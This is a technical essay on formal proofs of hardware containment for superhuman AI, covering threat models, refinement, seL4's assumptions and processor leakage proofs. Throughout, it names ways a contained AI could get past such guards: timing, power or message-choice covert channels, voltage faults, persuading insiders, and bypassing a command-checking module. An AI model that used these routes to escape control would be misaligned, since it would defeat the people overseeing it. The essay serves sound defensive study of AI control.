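# Threat-model assumptions in hardware containment proofs against superhuman AI

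## Containment, proof and threat model

A hardware containment proof is a mathematical argument that a machine will keep an AI system within set limits whatever the system does. A computer can check the argument line by line, but the argument rests on assumptions about the machine and about what the AI system can do to it. Most of the disagreement over these proofs concerns those assumptions. The machine may be a whole data centre, but a single chip is enough to illustrate such a proof.

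Suppose an AI system runs on a server, and one cable leads from the server to a network. A chip on the cable has a buffer that holds one outgoing 32-byte message, a comparator that looks for the message in a stored list of approved messages, and a gate on the outgoing wire. A single bit controls the gate. If the comparator finds the message in the list, the bit becomes 1 and the message goes out. Otherwise, the bit stays at 0, the chip wipes the buffer, and nothing reaches the network.

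Governments already use devices similar to this chip between classified networks and less sensitive ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on such equipment, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), sets the same basic rule of blocking every data flow by default and letting through only known good data. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* describes an even more similar device. Its designers write a formal grammar, an exact description of which messages are well formed, and convert it automatically into the configuration of a reprogrammable chip, so that malicious software on the processor behind the chip cannot send malicious data past it.

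Comparable designs for AI systems are mostly proposals. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose an "Interlock" for AI accelerators, the specialised processors on which large AI systems run. The Interlock would sit on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, and could monitor or control that flow while treating the accelerator as a black box. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and proposes a tamper-resistant module that would hold an AI system's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run all of the system's computation, with only a minimal interface to the outside.

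### Proving something about the chip

Nobody can prove a theorem about a piece of silicon directly. What engineers can do is write a *formal model*, a mathematical description of the device, and prove theorems about that. For the example chip, the formal model consists of a set of states (the contents of the buffer, the stored list, the gate bit), a starting state, and a rule *F*. Given the current state *s* and the 32 bytes *a* that arrive from the AI system, the rule gives the next state *s′* and the output *o* on the wire:

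(*s′*, *o*) = *F*(*s*, *a*)

A formal model can cover much more than this. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) described an application, its device drivers, the compiler and the processor as one mathematical object and proved the whole correct.

The *specification* is the property that the engineers want to establish. Here, it is that for every sequence of messages *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, … that the AI system could send, each output is either silence or a member of the approved list *P*. Testing cannot establish this because a single 32-byte message has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, roughly 10⁷⁷.

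A *proof* uses induction to avoid checking every sequence of messages. The engineers look for an invariant, a property that holds in every state the chip can reach. One example is "The stored list equals *P*, and the gate bit is 0 unless the buffer holds a member of *P*." They show that the starting state has this property. They then show that if a state has it, then whatever input *a* arrives, the next state has it too and the output in between is silence or a member of *P*. It follows that no sequence of messages, of any length, gets an unapproved message onto the wire, however intelligent the sender is.

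Engineers write more than one description of a chip. An abstract one might treat each message as a single step, while a detailed one tracks every register at every clock cycle. A *refinement* is a proved relation showing that the abstract description allows everything the detailed one does. Engineers can then prove safety once, on the abstract description, and the result also holds for the detailed one.

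The last ingredient is the *checker*, a program that reads a finished proof and confirms that each step follows by the rules of logic. Finding a proof can mean searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, but checking one is quick. The checker can also be small. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, describe one for the Metamath proof language that takes up 300 lines of Python. So it does not much matter who or what wrote the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents extensively to write proofs about xv6, a small operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines. The proofs run to about 1.6 million lines, but the two researchers did not have to inspect them because the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks every step.

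They did have to get the theorem and the formal model right themselves, because no checker can do that. They found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the formal description of the RISC-V processor, an existing description that the body in charge of RISC-V has adopted. A proof that relied on the faulty description would still have passed the checker.

Engineers mostly use three kinds of tool to find proofs. An *SMT solver* is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be satisfied at once. Engineers give it the chip's description and the claim that the specification fails. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the specification holds. A *Gröbner basis* is a standard form for a set of polynomials, used to test whether another polynomial follows from them. It suits arithmetic circuits, where an AND gate with inputs *x* and *y* and output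 *z* becomes the equation *z* − *xy* = 0. Interactive theorem provers such as Rocq (formerly Coq) leave the strategy to a person or an AI agent and check each step. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) combines computer algebra, symbolic execution and interactive proof, using them on different parts of a small server that flips one bit of state when an authenticated message arrives. Coq checked the combined result.

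### What the proof takes on trust

A *threat model* is a statement of what the adversary can and cannot do. For the example chip, it might be that the AI system knows the chip's complete design and can send any messages in any order, but cannot touch the chip, disturb its power supply, change the approved list, or influence anyone who can do these things. *Right to History* (2026) describes a kernel that records the actions of AI agents. Its entire threat model is that the kernel and hardware are trusted and the agent is not.

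A threat model can set no limit on an adversary's intelligence and still exclude some attacks. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) design a module that checks an AI system's commands before they reach a vehicle or other critical machinery. They assume an adversary of "infinite intelligence" that seeks catastrophe and has the full source code of everything it faces, but they place hardware-based attacks out of scope.

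MIT's *CPU Verification Lab* (2026), a course exercise in which students verify a small processor, explains that the verification tool's solver looks for a case that satisfies all the assumptions and still violates an assertion. The solver therefore never returns a case that breaks an assumption. Writing "the power supply is stable" into the threat model removes the unstable cases from the search but does not make the power supply any more stable.

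The *trusted computing base* is the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold, whether or not they deserve that trust. For the example chip, it includes the silicon, the stored list, the people who wrote the list and the specification, the programs that turned the design into a circuit layout, and the proof checker. The main attraction of the approach is that the base excludes the AI system. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) makes the same division in software. Its base includes the safety policy, the link between modelled events and real effects, and the verification tool and its compiler, but excludes the AI system, its training and its strategy.

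Engineers can shrink the trusted computing base but not eliminate it. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), all logical reasoning in Coq depends on the correctness of its kernel, which checks proofs, and of some surrounding routines.

An *excluded channel* is a way to affect the device or the outside world that the formal model or the threat model leaves out. The example chip has several such channels.

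One is the *side channel*, leakage through timing, power, emissions or another effect not meant to carry information. The comparator may draw slightly different current for different bytes, including bytes in messages it rejects. Someone with a probe on the power line could then read messages that never crossed the gate. The AI system could also signal through timing, leaving one millisecond between approved messages for a 0 and two milliseconds for a 1. The formal model above has no variable for current or elapsed time, so the theorem remains true even if information leaks in these ways. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which concerns facilities that hold AI weights, lists radio-frequency shielding and power conditioning among its measures.

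The specification itself permits a related leak. If the approved list has 1,024 entries, each choice of entry by the AI system carries ten bits, and the system could agree on a code with a confederate on the network. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* notes that when messages are complex, a guard can reduce covert leakage but is unlikely to eliminate it.

A *fault* is a physical event that makes a circuit compute something other than what it was designed to compute. On the example chip, a brief dip in the supply voltage might set the gate bit to 1 even though the comparator found no match. Attackers deliberately cause faults in real devices. Petrie and Aarne describe how attackers replace the low-level software that a device loads at start-up, then disturb the voltage at the exact moment the device checks the software's signature. An unprotected device can accept the forged software.

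An *insider* is a person with legitimate authority or access who may misuse it or be induced to. For example, if the engineer who updates the approved list adds a message that should not be there, the chip will pass it, as designed. The result is the same whatever her motives, so *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* groups "malicious or deceived insiders" together.

Two hardware features offer partial defences. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates and encrypts a program's memory, even from the machine's own operating system. *AI Security Priorities* says that TEEs offer some security but were not designed to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. *Tamper response* hardware detects physical intrusion and erases its secrets. The example chip might sit in a case with a fine conductive mesh in its walls. If a drill breaks the mesh,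 the mesh's electrical properties change and the chip deletes its keys before the drill gets through. Some designs also permanently disable the device.

### The question

Advocates of provable safety, most prominently Tegmark and Omohundro, hold that no intelligence can do what is provably impossible. Tegmark (2023), in the short talk *Provably Safe AI*, extends this claim to harm that the laws of physics rule out. Critics reply that the proof concerns a formal model and does not show that the physical chip on the cable matches it.

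Taken literally, the two statements do not conflict. What the engineers have proved is a *relative guarantee*, one that holds only if its listed assumptions are true of the real device. In symbols it has the form

*A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ ⇒ only approved messages leave.

For the example chip, *A*₁ might be that the silicon computes *F*, *A*₂ that nobody alters the stored list, and *A*₃ that the wire is the only way out. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from these assumptions. Support for each assumption must come from elsewhere, usually from inspection and testing, neither of which gives certainty.

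How much this matters depends on the adversary. Here, a *superhuman adversary* is an AI system that is better than its designers at finding flaws but still bound by physics and by the resources it can reach. Those limits make it impractical to guess a 256-bit key. Wang and colleagues calculate that if each of 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor, the expected time would be about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. Greater intelligence would not speed up blind guessing, but the AI might find a way to avoid guessing, since nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no shortcut. The strength of those ciphers is therefore another of the proof's assumptions, *A*.

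Designers who face human attackers can often leave an assumption unproved because exploiting it would take rare skill or a great deal of money. The argument from rare skill is much weaker against an adversary that is better than the designers at finding flaws. The argument from resources may still hold, since an AI system behind the example chip has no hands and cannot drill into the case, although it may be able to persuade somebody who can. A valid proof leaves no flaw to exploit in the step from assumptions to conclusion, so the system can get out only through a false assumption. The value of a containment proof therefore depends on whether the system would find a false assumption that it could exploit. That depends in part on how many of the assumptions engineers can prove and how much confidence the rest deserve.

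## How a proof covers every action the AI could take

The formal model of the example chip does not describe how the AI system chooses its messages. A more intelligent system will choose more cleverly, but from the same set of messages, and the proof covers all of them.

The theorem also covers long-term plans. A *strategy* is a rule that determines the AI system's next message from everything the system has sent and observed so far. Running any strategy against the chip produces some sequence *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, …, and the theorem holds for every sequence. A strategy that involves chance still produces one sequence each time it runs. The engineers therefore don't have to list the strategies or guess which one the AI system will use.

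A proof covers every action the AI could take only if it covers input sequences of every length. Some model checkers, which are programs that automatically search the states of a hardware design, check only sequences of limited length. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) explains that full model checking considers input sequences of unlimited length, while bounded model checking considers only those of up to *k* steps. A bounded proof would not cover an AI system that behaved well for *k* steps and attacked on the next.

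*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) treats a language model as an adversary limited only by the kinds of request it can make. With ten permitted kinds and an eleventh symbol for everything else, there are 11⁸ possible sequences of eight requests, or about 214 million. A computer can check them all, but this check does not cover a ninth request. Metere ties the eight-request limit to the length of a buffer in the software that runs the model, so this part of his guarantee depends on the buffer.

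Induction removes the limit on length, and engineers can apply it to real processor designs. In *VeriCHERI*, Duque Antón, Jauch and colleagues (2024) examined a RISC-V processor with CHERI, a form of memory protection in which the hardware enforces bounds and permissions carried by every pointer. They wanted to prove that no program could reach memory outside its permissions. They used a symbolic address, a number that the solver may set to anything, instead of considering programs one at a time. They then checked two kinds of property. If the current permissions exclude this address, the processor must not access it in this clock cycle, and the permissions must still exclude it one cycle later. The solver may also choose the starting state, so checks of one or two cycles cover runs of any length.

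The exercise exposed security bugs in the design, including one that might allow a timing attack similar to Meltdown, in which a program infers protected data from how long operations take. The method assumes the memory works correctly.

### An AI system as a procedure with no body

Moon and Varshney turn this reasoning into a general theorem about the agentic framework, the software layer through which an AI agent reads files and calls tools. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the AI system as a procedure that returns a value of type Action. The procedure has no body, meaning no code specifies how it produces the value. The verifier has no information about the value except its type, so the proof must hold for every value of that type. Verification engineers call this *havoc*.

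The theorem relates two machines: an abstract model, which briefly describes safe behaviour, and an implementation, which describes in detail what the framework does. In each machine, a step takes a state and an action and produces a new state and a boundary event, such as a file read. Both machines must respond to every action, and a rejected action counts as a step with no outside effect. A policy classifies each step as safe or unsafe.

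The implementation refines the abstract model if engineers can say which states and events of the two machines correspond, in such a way that three conditions hold:

1. The two starting states correspond.
2. Whenever the machines are in corresponding states and the implementation takes a step on some action, the abstract model can take a step on the same action, with a corresponding event and a corresponding new state.
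3. For each matched pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies its policy, the implementation's step satisfies its own.

This kind of refinement is called a *forward simulation* because the abstract model follows the implementation forward, one step at a time. Theorem 3.2 in the paper states that if every step of the abstract model is safe whatever actions arrive, and the implementation refines the abstract model, then every step of the implementation is safe, whatever chooses the actions.

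For any AI system and any run of the implementation that it produces, the starting states correspond by condition 1. Condition 2 supplies an abstract step to match each of the AI system's actions in turn, which gives a run of the abstract model on exactly the actions that the AI system chose. Every step of that run is safe by the first premise, and condition 3 carries the safety of each step across to the implementation. The proof's only assumption about the AI system is that each of its actions belongs to the type Action.

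Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, through an interface with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one workspace folder and call only tools on an approved list, and it caps the number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

The proof was feasible largely because the interface is so narrow. If one of the four actions had been "run this shell command", the proof would still have covered every action, but the policy would have had to handle everything a shell can do.

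A proof that covers every action also achieves little if the property it proves is badly chosen. In a second trial, on an agent that retrieves documents, Moon and Varshney had a language model write the specification. When the language model could see the source code, it left the specification's record of tool calls permanently empty, because this agent kept its record of documents elsewhere. The statement "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true only because no calls were recorded. Dafny and three further checks meant to catch weak specifications all accepted the proof, although it did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

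The theorem concerns events in the model. Corollary 3.3 extends it to the deployed system, provided that every externally visible effect of that system corresponds to some event in the model. Moon and Varshney call this condition *effect exclusivity* and assume it without proof. A program that opened a network connection without going through the framework would violate it. The equivalent for the example chip is assumption *A*₃, that the wire is the only way out. A signal in the chip's power draw would violate that assumption.

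This result is about software, but the same reasoning applies to hardware because the theorem requires only states, actions and events. On a chip, the action is the pattern of bits on the input wires during one clock cycle, and the event is the pattern on the output wires. Engineers would still have to prove the refinement separately for each chip.

*Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presents comparable work for hardware security modules, small devices that hold secret keys and perform tasks such as signing. The adversary has taken over the computer the module is attached to. It can set every input wire and read every output wire in every clock cycle, as an AI system could behind the example chip. The proof runs through five levels of description. For one module, the top level is a 40-line specification, and the bottom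 is a circuit of 13,500 lines of Verilog (a language for describing hardware) that runs 2,300 lines of code. One operation in the specification corresponds to millions of clock cycles in the circuit.

The property they prove is also stronger than the one for the example chip. They show that an emulator with access only to the specification could reproduce everything that appears on the module's wires, so the wires reveal nothing beyond what the specification allows, even through the number of cycles an operation takes. The result covers only digital signals on the wires.

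### One gate, worked in full

A single component of the example chip is enough to show what such a proof looks like in detail, and how a correct one can miss a way out. The gate on the outgoing wire has two inputs. One is the permission bit *e*, which the comparator sets. The other is the data bit *d*, which the AI system chooses, since it wrote the message. The output is

*out* = *e* AND *d*

The engineers want to prove that when *e* is 0, *out* is 0. They give an SMT solver the gate's equation and two constraints that describe a failure, *e* = 0 and *out* = 1. They leave *d* unconstrained to represent the AI system's freedom to choose any value. The solver finds the constraints unsatisfiable because *e* = 0 closes the gate, which forces *out* to be 0 for every value of *d*.

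In the algebraic proof, the AND gate becomes the equation *out* = *ed*, and the claim to prove becomes

(1 − *e*) · *out* = 0

If *e* is 0, the first factor is 1, so *out* has to be 0. If *e* is 1, the equation holds whatever *out* is. Substituting *ed* for *out* gives

(1 − *e*) · *ed* = *ed* − *e*²*d*

The bit *e* is either 0 or 1, so *e*² = *e*. Replacing *e*² with *e* leaves *ed* − *ed*. The remainder is therefore zero, so the claim follows from the gate's equation. The proof never assigns *d* a value, so the claim holds whether *d* is 0 or 1.

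Now suppose that some physical disturbance can force the output high. Let *f* be 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise. The gate becomes

*out* = (*e* AND *d*) OR *f*

The solver's query now has a solution, with *e* = 0, *f* = 1, *out* = 1 and *d* taking either value. In the algebra, NOT *x* is 1 − *x*, so *x* OR *y* is 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), or *x* + *y* − *xy*. The output is therefore *ed* + *f* − *edf*, and the claim expands to

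(1 − *e*) · *out* = (1 − *e*)*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f* − (1 − *e*)*edf*

The first and last terms on the right both contain (1 − *e*)*e*, which is *e* − *e*² and therefore 0. What remains is

(1 − *e*)*f*

*Avoiding Big Integers* (Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen, 2026) explains that when a non-zero remainder contains only the circuit's inputs, any choice of inputs that makes it non-zero is a counterexample. Here the remainder (1 − *e*)*f* is non-zero only if *e* is 0 and *f* is 1, which is the failure the solver found.

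The remainder no longer contains the data bit *d*, so with the gate closed, the output equals *f* whatever the AI system puts in its message. If *f* were stuck at 1, the wire would stay high and carry very little information to the network. But if the AI system could switch *f* on and off, it could use *f* as a second data wire with no gate.

The first proof is still correct, because leaving out *f* is the same as doing the second calculation with *f* = 0. Engineers can add *f* = 0 to their list of assumptions and get a remainder of zero again, and others can then ask what would make that assumption false. The variable *f* does not cover every possible fault. A voltage dip that set *e* itself to 1 would need its own variable.

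### A bit as a range of voltages

Both calculations relied on *e*² − *e* = 0, which rests on the physical assumption that the wire carrying *e* is always at exactly 0 or exactly 1. Without this assumption, the first calculation would stop at *e*(1 − *e*)*d*, which is not zero if *d* is 1 and *e* is between 0 and 1. Hofstadler and colleagues impose the equation only on a circuit's inputs because, in the model, a gate that receives exact bits also outputs an exact bit.

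The equation defines the set of values the proof covers, as the type Action does in Dafny. The PocketFlow proof relies on a parser to turn the language model's raw text into a value of that type. A proof about a chip relies on transistors to turn voltages into bits.

*Unfaithful Glitch Propagation in Existing Binary Circuit Models* (Függer, Nowak and Schmid, 2013) uses a more physical description. A low range of voltages counts as 0, a high range counts as 1, and the gap between them counts as neither. A signal has to cross this gap whenever it changes. If a storage element captures a signal partway across, the element's own voltage may stay in the gap for a while, a condition known as *metastability*. There is no fixed time by which the element is guaranteed to settle.

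The same difficulty arises outside electronics. *Buridan's Principle* (2016) holds that nothing can make a discrete decision about a continuously varying input within a bounded time. The name comes from the ass that starves between two bales of hay. Suppose the animal's later position depends continuously on where it starts. If some starting points lead it to the left bale and others to the right, then some in between leave it at neither when time runs out. Engineers deal with this by giving signals longer to settle, which can make a late decision extraordinarily unlikely, so *e*² = *e* is an excellent approximation on a well-designed chip.

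A timing model can still lead to false conclusions about very short pulses. Függer and colleagues studied circuits that must filter out pulses below a certain length. Physical circuits can do this, but not within any fixed time. If a model treats every signal as 0 or 1 and every delay as constant, it implies that no circuit can do it, while models in which the delay varies with recent activity imply that a circuit can do it within a fixed time. An engineer using a varying-delay model could therefore prove that a filter always settles by a deadline, and a proof checker would accept the proof, even though no physical circuit can meet that specification.

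Függer and colleagues found that none of the 0-or-1 models known to them matched physical circuits on this problem. *Faithful Glitch Propagation in Binary Circuit Models* (2014) presents one that does, but leaves modelling metastability to future work.

### Algebra on real circuits

Engineers can verify a two-input gate by checking all four cases, but a 64-bit multiplier has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, too many to check one by one. They can use algebra instead, and this method is most developed for multipliers. The specification is a single polynomial, the output number minus the product of the two input numbers, with each number written as a weighted sum of its bits. The verification tool replaces each output bit with the polynomial for the gate that produces it, then does the same for that gate's inputs, and continues until only the circuit's inputs are left. If everything cancels, the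 circuit multiplies correctly for every pair of inputs.

The smallest useful case is a half adder, which adds two bits *a* and *b* to give a sum bit *s* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab* and a carry bit *c* = *ab*. The carry is worth 2, so the specification is 2*c* + *s* − *a* − *b*. Substituting gives

2*ab* + (*a* + *b* − 2*ab*) − *a* − *b* = 0

Computing a Gröbner basis for an arbitrary set of polynomials can take an impractical amount of computation. For circuits, this step is unnecessary because the gate polynomials already form a Gröbner basis if the tool orders the variables from the outputs back to the inputs. However, the intermediate expressions can still grow to millions of terms before they cancel.

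SAT solvers, which decide whether a formula whose variables are all true or false has a solution, are not an easy alternative. Li, Li and Xu (2026) note in *Arisca* that SAT and SMT solvers excel at control logic but often need exponential time for heavily optimised arithmetic.

The best current tools mix methods. TalisMan2.0, which Hofstadler and colleagues built, samples the behaviour of part of the circuit and guesses a linear equation that its wires might satisfy. A SAT solver then proves or refutes the guess, and the tool uses the proved equations to simplify the specification. If this becomes too slow, the tool substitutes gate by gate instead. It also works modulo several small primes at once, because the specification of a 64-bit multiplier contains coefficients as large as 2¹²⁷.

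Hofstadler and colleagues tested TalisMan2.0 on 207 correct multipliers. Of these, 192 were 64-bit designs with a regular structure, and the other 15 were 32-, 64- and 128-bit designs that optimisation software had rearranged. TalisMan2.0 verified all of them within the 300-second limit for each. It verified 98 when it used only the linear equations and 79 when it used only the substitution.

Li and colleagues report similar results on a partly different set of circuits, with a longer time limit of 10,000 seconds. Their tool verified all 310 unsigned 64-bit multipliers in the set, while one rival tool wrongly rejected some of these correct designs. It verified 277 of them after one standard optimisation procedure and 222 after a different one. Optimisation merges gates and blurs the boundaries between adders, which makes it harder to find the adders that the algebra relies on. The tool also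 verified a signed multiplier for 127-bit and 129-bit inputs in 35 seconds. It took about a third of a second to verify a circuit that multiplies two lists of sixteen 8-bit numbers and adds up the products, a basic operation in AI accelerators.

These results concern functional correctness, meaning that the circuit computes the right answer. Containment is a different property, which limits what may leave the device. For example, a correct multiplier with one input fixed at 1 would pass any message through to the network.

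Functional correctness can nevertheless be a necessary step in a containment proof. The example chip only compares bytes, which is the kind of logic that SAT solvers handle well. A more flexible guard might release any message with a valid public-key signature. Checking such a signature generally involves arithmetic on very large numbers, and a wrong product could make the guard accept a forgery. The containment proof for that guard would therefore have to include a proof that its multiplier is correct, and would depend on that proof's assumptions. The gate polynomials in both tools describe gates that never fail. The 64-bit multipliers that Li and colleagues analysed average roughly 3,500 adders each, and each adder is made of several gates, so a proof about one such multiplier leaves out a variable like *f* in thousands of places.

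## What published proofs leave out

Proofs about whole systems leave out more than gate faults, and some developers list the omissions. The developers of seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart), publish an unusually full list.

### A verified kernel

The seL4 developers have proved that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification requires. In some configurations, they have also proved that no program can alter another's data, or learn from it, without authorisation. A device that ran an AI system next to other software would need both guarantees. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take on trust:

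- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct. This code mostly handles entry to and exit from the kernel.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel properly and put it into a consistent starting state.
- Nobody has tampered with the hardware, which works as the formal model predicts and stays within its operating conditions.
- The assembly code manages the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations correctly, and these have no effect on what the kernel does.
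- The developers have found every condition under which the kernel's own use of virtual memory behaves normally. They proved that the kernel meets the conditions on their list, but no machine has checked that the list is complete.
- No device other than the processor and its memory-management unit accesses memory directly, or any device that does so behaves itself. A faulty or malicious device with direct memory access (DMA) could overwrite the kernel.
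- The hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. Only the confidentiality proof needs this assumption.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. The developers say that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

*From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) presented the original confidentiality proof, which covered 8,830 lines of C. The system divides programs into partitions that take turns on a single processor core. The definition of confidentiality applies to any partition *p* and any two states of the whole system that look the same to *p* and to the scheduler. If the policy lets the running partition send information to *p*, the two states must also look the same to the running partition.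 The theorem is that after one step from each state, the results still look the same to *p*. This means *p* can learn only from itself, the scheduler and partitions permitted to send it information.

Two states "look the same" to a partition if its registers and the memory it can access hold the same values in both. This comparison omits elapsed time, which a program can exploit because the kernel usually finishes a system call (a program's request to the kernel) before it responds to the timer. A partition that makes a long call just before its turn ends therefore delays the next partition, which could read the delay as a signal. Murray and colleagues also mention caches and processor temperature as possible channels. They leave all of these to "complementary techniques", which depend on the risks of each deployment.

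Murray and colleagues also had to deal with a weakness of refinement. Suppose a specification allows a visible bit to be either 0 or 1. Code that always copies a secret bit into the visible one refines this specification, because it does only what the specification allows, but it reveals the secret. A proof that only approved messages leave a device carries over from an abstract description to a detailed one, but a proof of confidentiality may not. They therefore used a stricter definition of confidentiality, which rules out unexplained choices that a program could see. If the kernel reads from a channel that the specification omits, the proof fails and exposes the omission, but a channel that the kernel never reads, such as an undocumented hardware interface, goes undetected.

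Developers can remove some assumptions later. In 2013, Murray and colleagues had to assume that the compiler and 450 lines of assembly code were correct. On some architectures, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output against the C code, and the seL4 developers have proved an earlier version of the boot code correct. But they expect some physical assumptions always to remain. If a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, for example, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

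The assumptions behind seL4's correctness proof were the kernel's weak part even without a superhuman adversary, which suggests that failures are likely there. The developers report no functional defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the code that depends on assumptions about hardware and compilers. These self-reported figures come from tests and ordinary use as well as deployment, so they do not measure how the kernel would fare against a superhuman adversary.

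### Proofs about processor designs

The seL4 developers assume that the processor behaves as they modeled it. Other researchers try to prove such things about the processor itself. *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues, 2018) introduced UPEC, a method of searching for ways a program could obtain a secret it has no permission to read.

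The engineers give a SAT solver two copies of the processor's logic, with memories that are identical except for the secret. Both copies start in the same state. The property to prove is that, if the hardware is protecting the secret, everything a program can see matches between the copies in every later clock cycle. Any difference must come from the secret, so it is a leak. The solver may choose any user-level program and any pair of secrets. As in the CHERI proof, it may also choose the starting state. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) explains that this starting state represents every possible history of inputs.

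The method uncovered an attack that Fadiheh and colleagues named Orc. The attacking program writes to one line of the processor's cache, tries to load the secret, and then uses the loaded value as an address. The processor blocks the illegal load, but the next instruction is already under way. If the secret points to the cache line the program just wrote to, that instruction has to wait, and the sequence takes slightly longer. By trying up to 256 cache lines, the program learns eight bits of the secret. The original processor design was not vulnerable. Fadiheh and colleagues made it vulnerable by changing 17 of its roughly 250,000 lines of code. The change made the processor faster and caused no functional error for ordinary verification to find.

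For a complete proof, the solver might have to check as many clock cycles as the design needs to reach its most remote state, which is infeasible for most realistic chips. Fadiheh and colleagues instead recommend checking as many cycles as the longest memory transaction takes. Even a one-cycle check raises an alert when secret data enters an internal register. Some alerts are harmless, but engineers need further proofs to show that the data goes no further. They also assume that the cache works correctly and that the operating system does not fetch a secret and then immediately hand control to a malicious program.

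Duque Antón and colleagues later adapted UPEC for their CHERI proof. Another later version, in *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023), covers programs that handle secrets legitimately, with an attacker who sees only how long the programs' operations take. All of these versions model digital values at successive clock cycles, with no variable for heat or supply voltage.

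A second approach makes the choice of what the attacker can see explicit. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, proposed contracts between hardware and software that specify what a processor may leak. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives a general definition. The contract produces a list of permitted leaks for each run of a program, and a function called ATK produces a list of what the attacker observes. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every pair of starting states that agree on hidden internals such as the cache,

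same permitted leaks ⇒ same attacker observations.

Reineke's example is a processor that takes 32 cycles to divide two numbers, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. If ATK reports when each instruction finishes, this processor satisfies a contract that allows the divisor to leak. It does not satisfy one that allows only the number being divided to leak, because dividing 0 by 0 takes one cycle and dividing 0 by 42 takes 32.

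Such a proof covers every program and every pair of starting data, but only one choice of ATK, the model of what an attacker can observe. If ATK includes only timing, the theorem does not cover leaks through power consumption. Engineers can choose a different ATK, and Reineke describes a project that verified a small processor, Ibex, against attackers who measure its power. That proof would depend on how well its model of power consumption matched the real chip.

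Processor complexity also limits these proofs. Reineke reports that the LeaVe tool has verified three fairly simple open-source processors, while the method in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* has handled one of those three and a simple out-of-order design. Most commercial processor designs are secret, so outside researchers cannot verify them, and they are probably too complex for their makers to verify with current methods. Researchers test the finished chips instead, and have found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

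Reineke's account of cryptographic software shows how a false hardware contract can undermine a security proof. Programmers believed that their code would not leak secrets through timing if no branch, memory address or variable-time operation depended on a secret. Spectre and related attacks showed that modern processors did not satisfy this contract, because they run instructions ahead of time on a guess, and discarded instructions can leave traces of secret data in the cache. A proof that a program met the conditions was still correct, but it did not imply that the secrets were safe on those processors.

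Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, remove the contract from the assumptions by proving both sides. They verified a small pipelined processor that guesses branches and handles interrupts, and joined this proof to one about an encryption program. The combined theorem implies that there is a fixed function *f* such that

timing after *m* cycles = *f*(*m*, public data).

The secret is not among the inputs to *f*, so it cannot affect the timing, even through an undiscovered channel. Rocq checked the proof. Lau and colleagues limit this result to timing measured in whole clock cycles. They exclude power consumption, timing differences within a cycle and all attacks that involve physical access.

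### Certification makes the same exclusions

Similar assumptions appear in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. Its highest assurance level, EAL7, requires less proof than seL4 has. According to Murray and colleagues, EAL7 requires a formal high-level design, but only a semiformal low-level design and an informal treatment of the code.

Evaluators often work from a *protection profile*, which lists the threats a type of product must withstand and the assumptions about where it will operate. The Common Criteria profile for network devices, such as routers, includes the assumptions that the site protects the device from physical attack (A.PHYSICAL_PROTECTION) and that administrators are competent and have no malicious intent (A.TRUSTED_ADMINISTRATOR). A certificate for the example chip on these terms would not cover an intruder who drilled into the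 case or an engineer who deliberately approved a harmful message.

A protection profile makes clear who is responsible for the threats it excludes. The organisation that installs the device has to provide a locked room and choose the administrators. A theorem with the same assumptions doesn't specify who has to do these things.

### Proofs aimed at superhuman AI

Researchers who have superhuman AI in mind remove the limits on the adversary's intelligence in their threat models but keep most of the limits on what it can physically do.

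Wang and colleagues assume an adversary with "infinite intelligence", but they consider only attacks made through software or a network, including attacks on hardware. They exclude attacks by physical means, such as using a robot to solder the AI system's output directly to a machine's controls, bypassing the module that checks commands.

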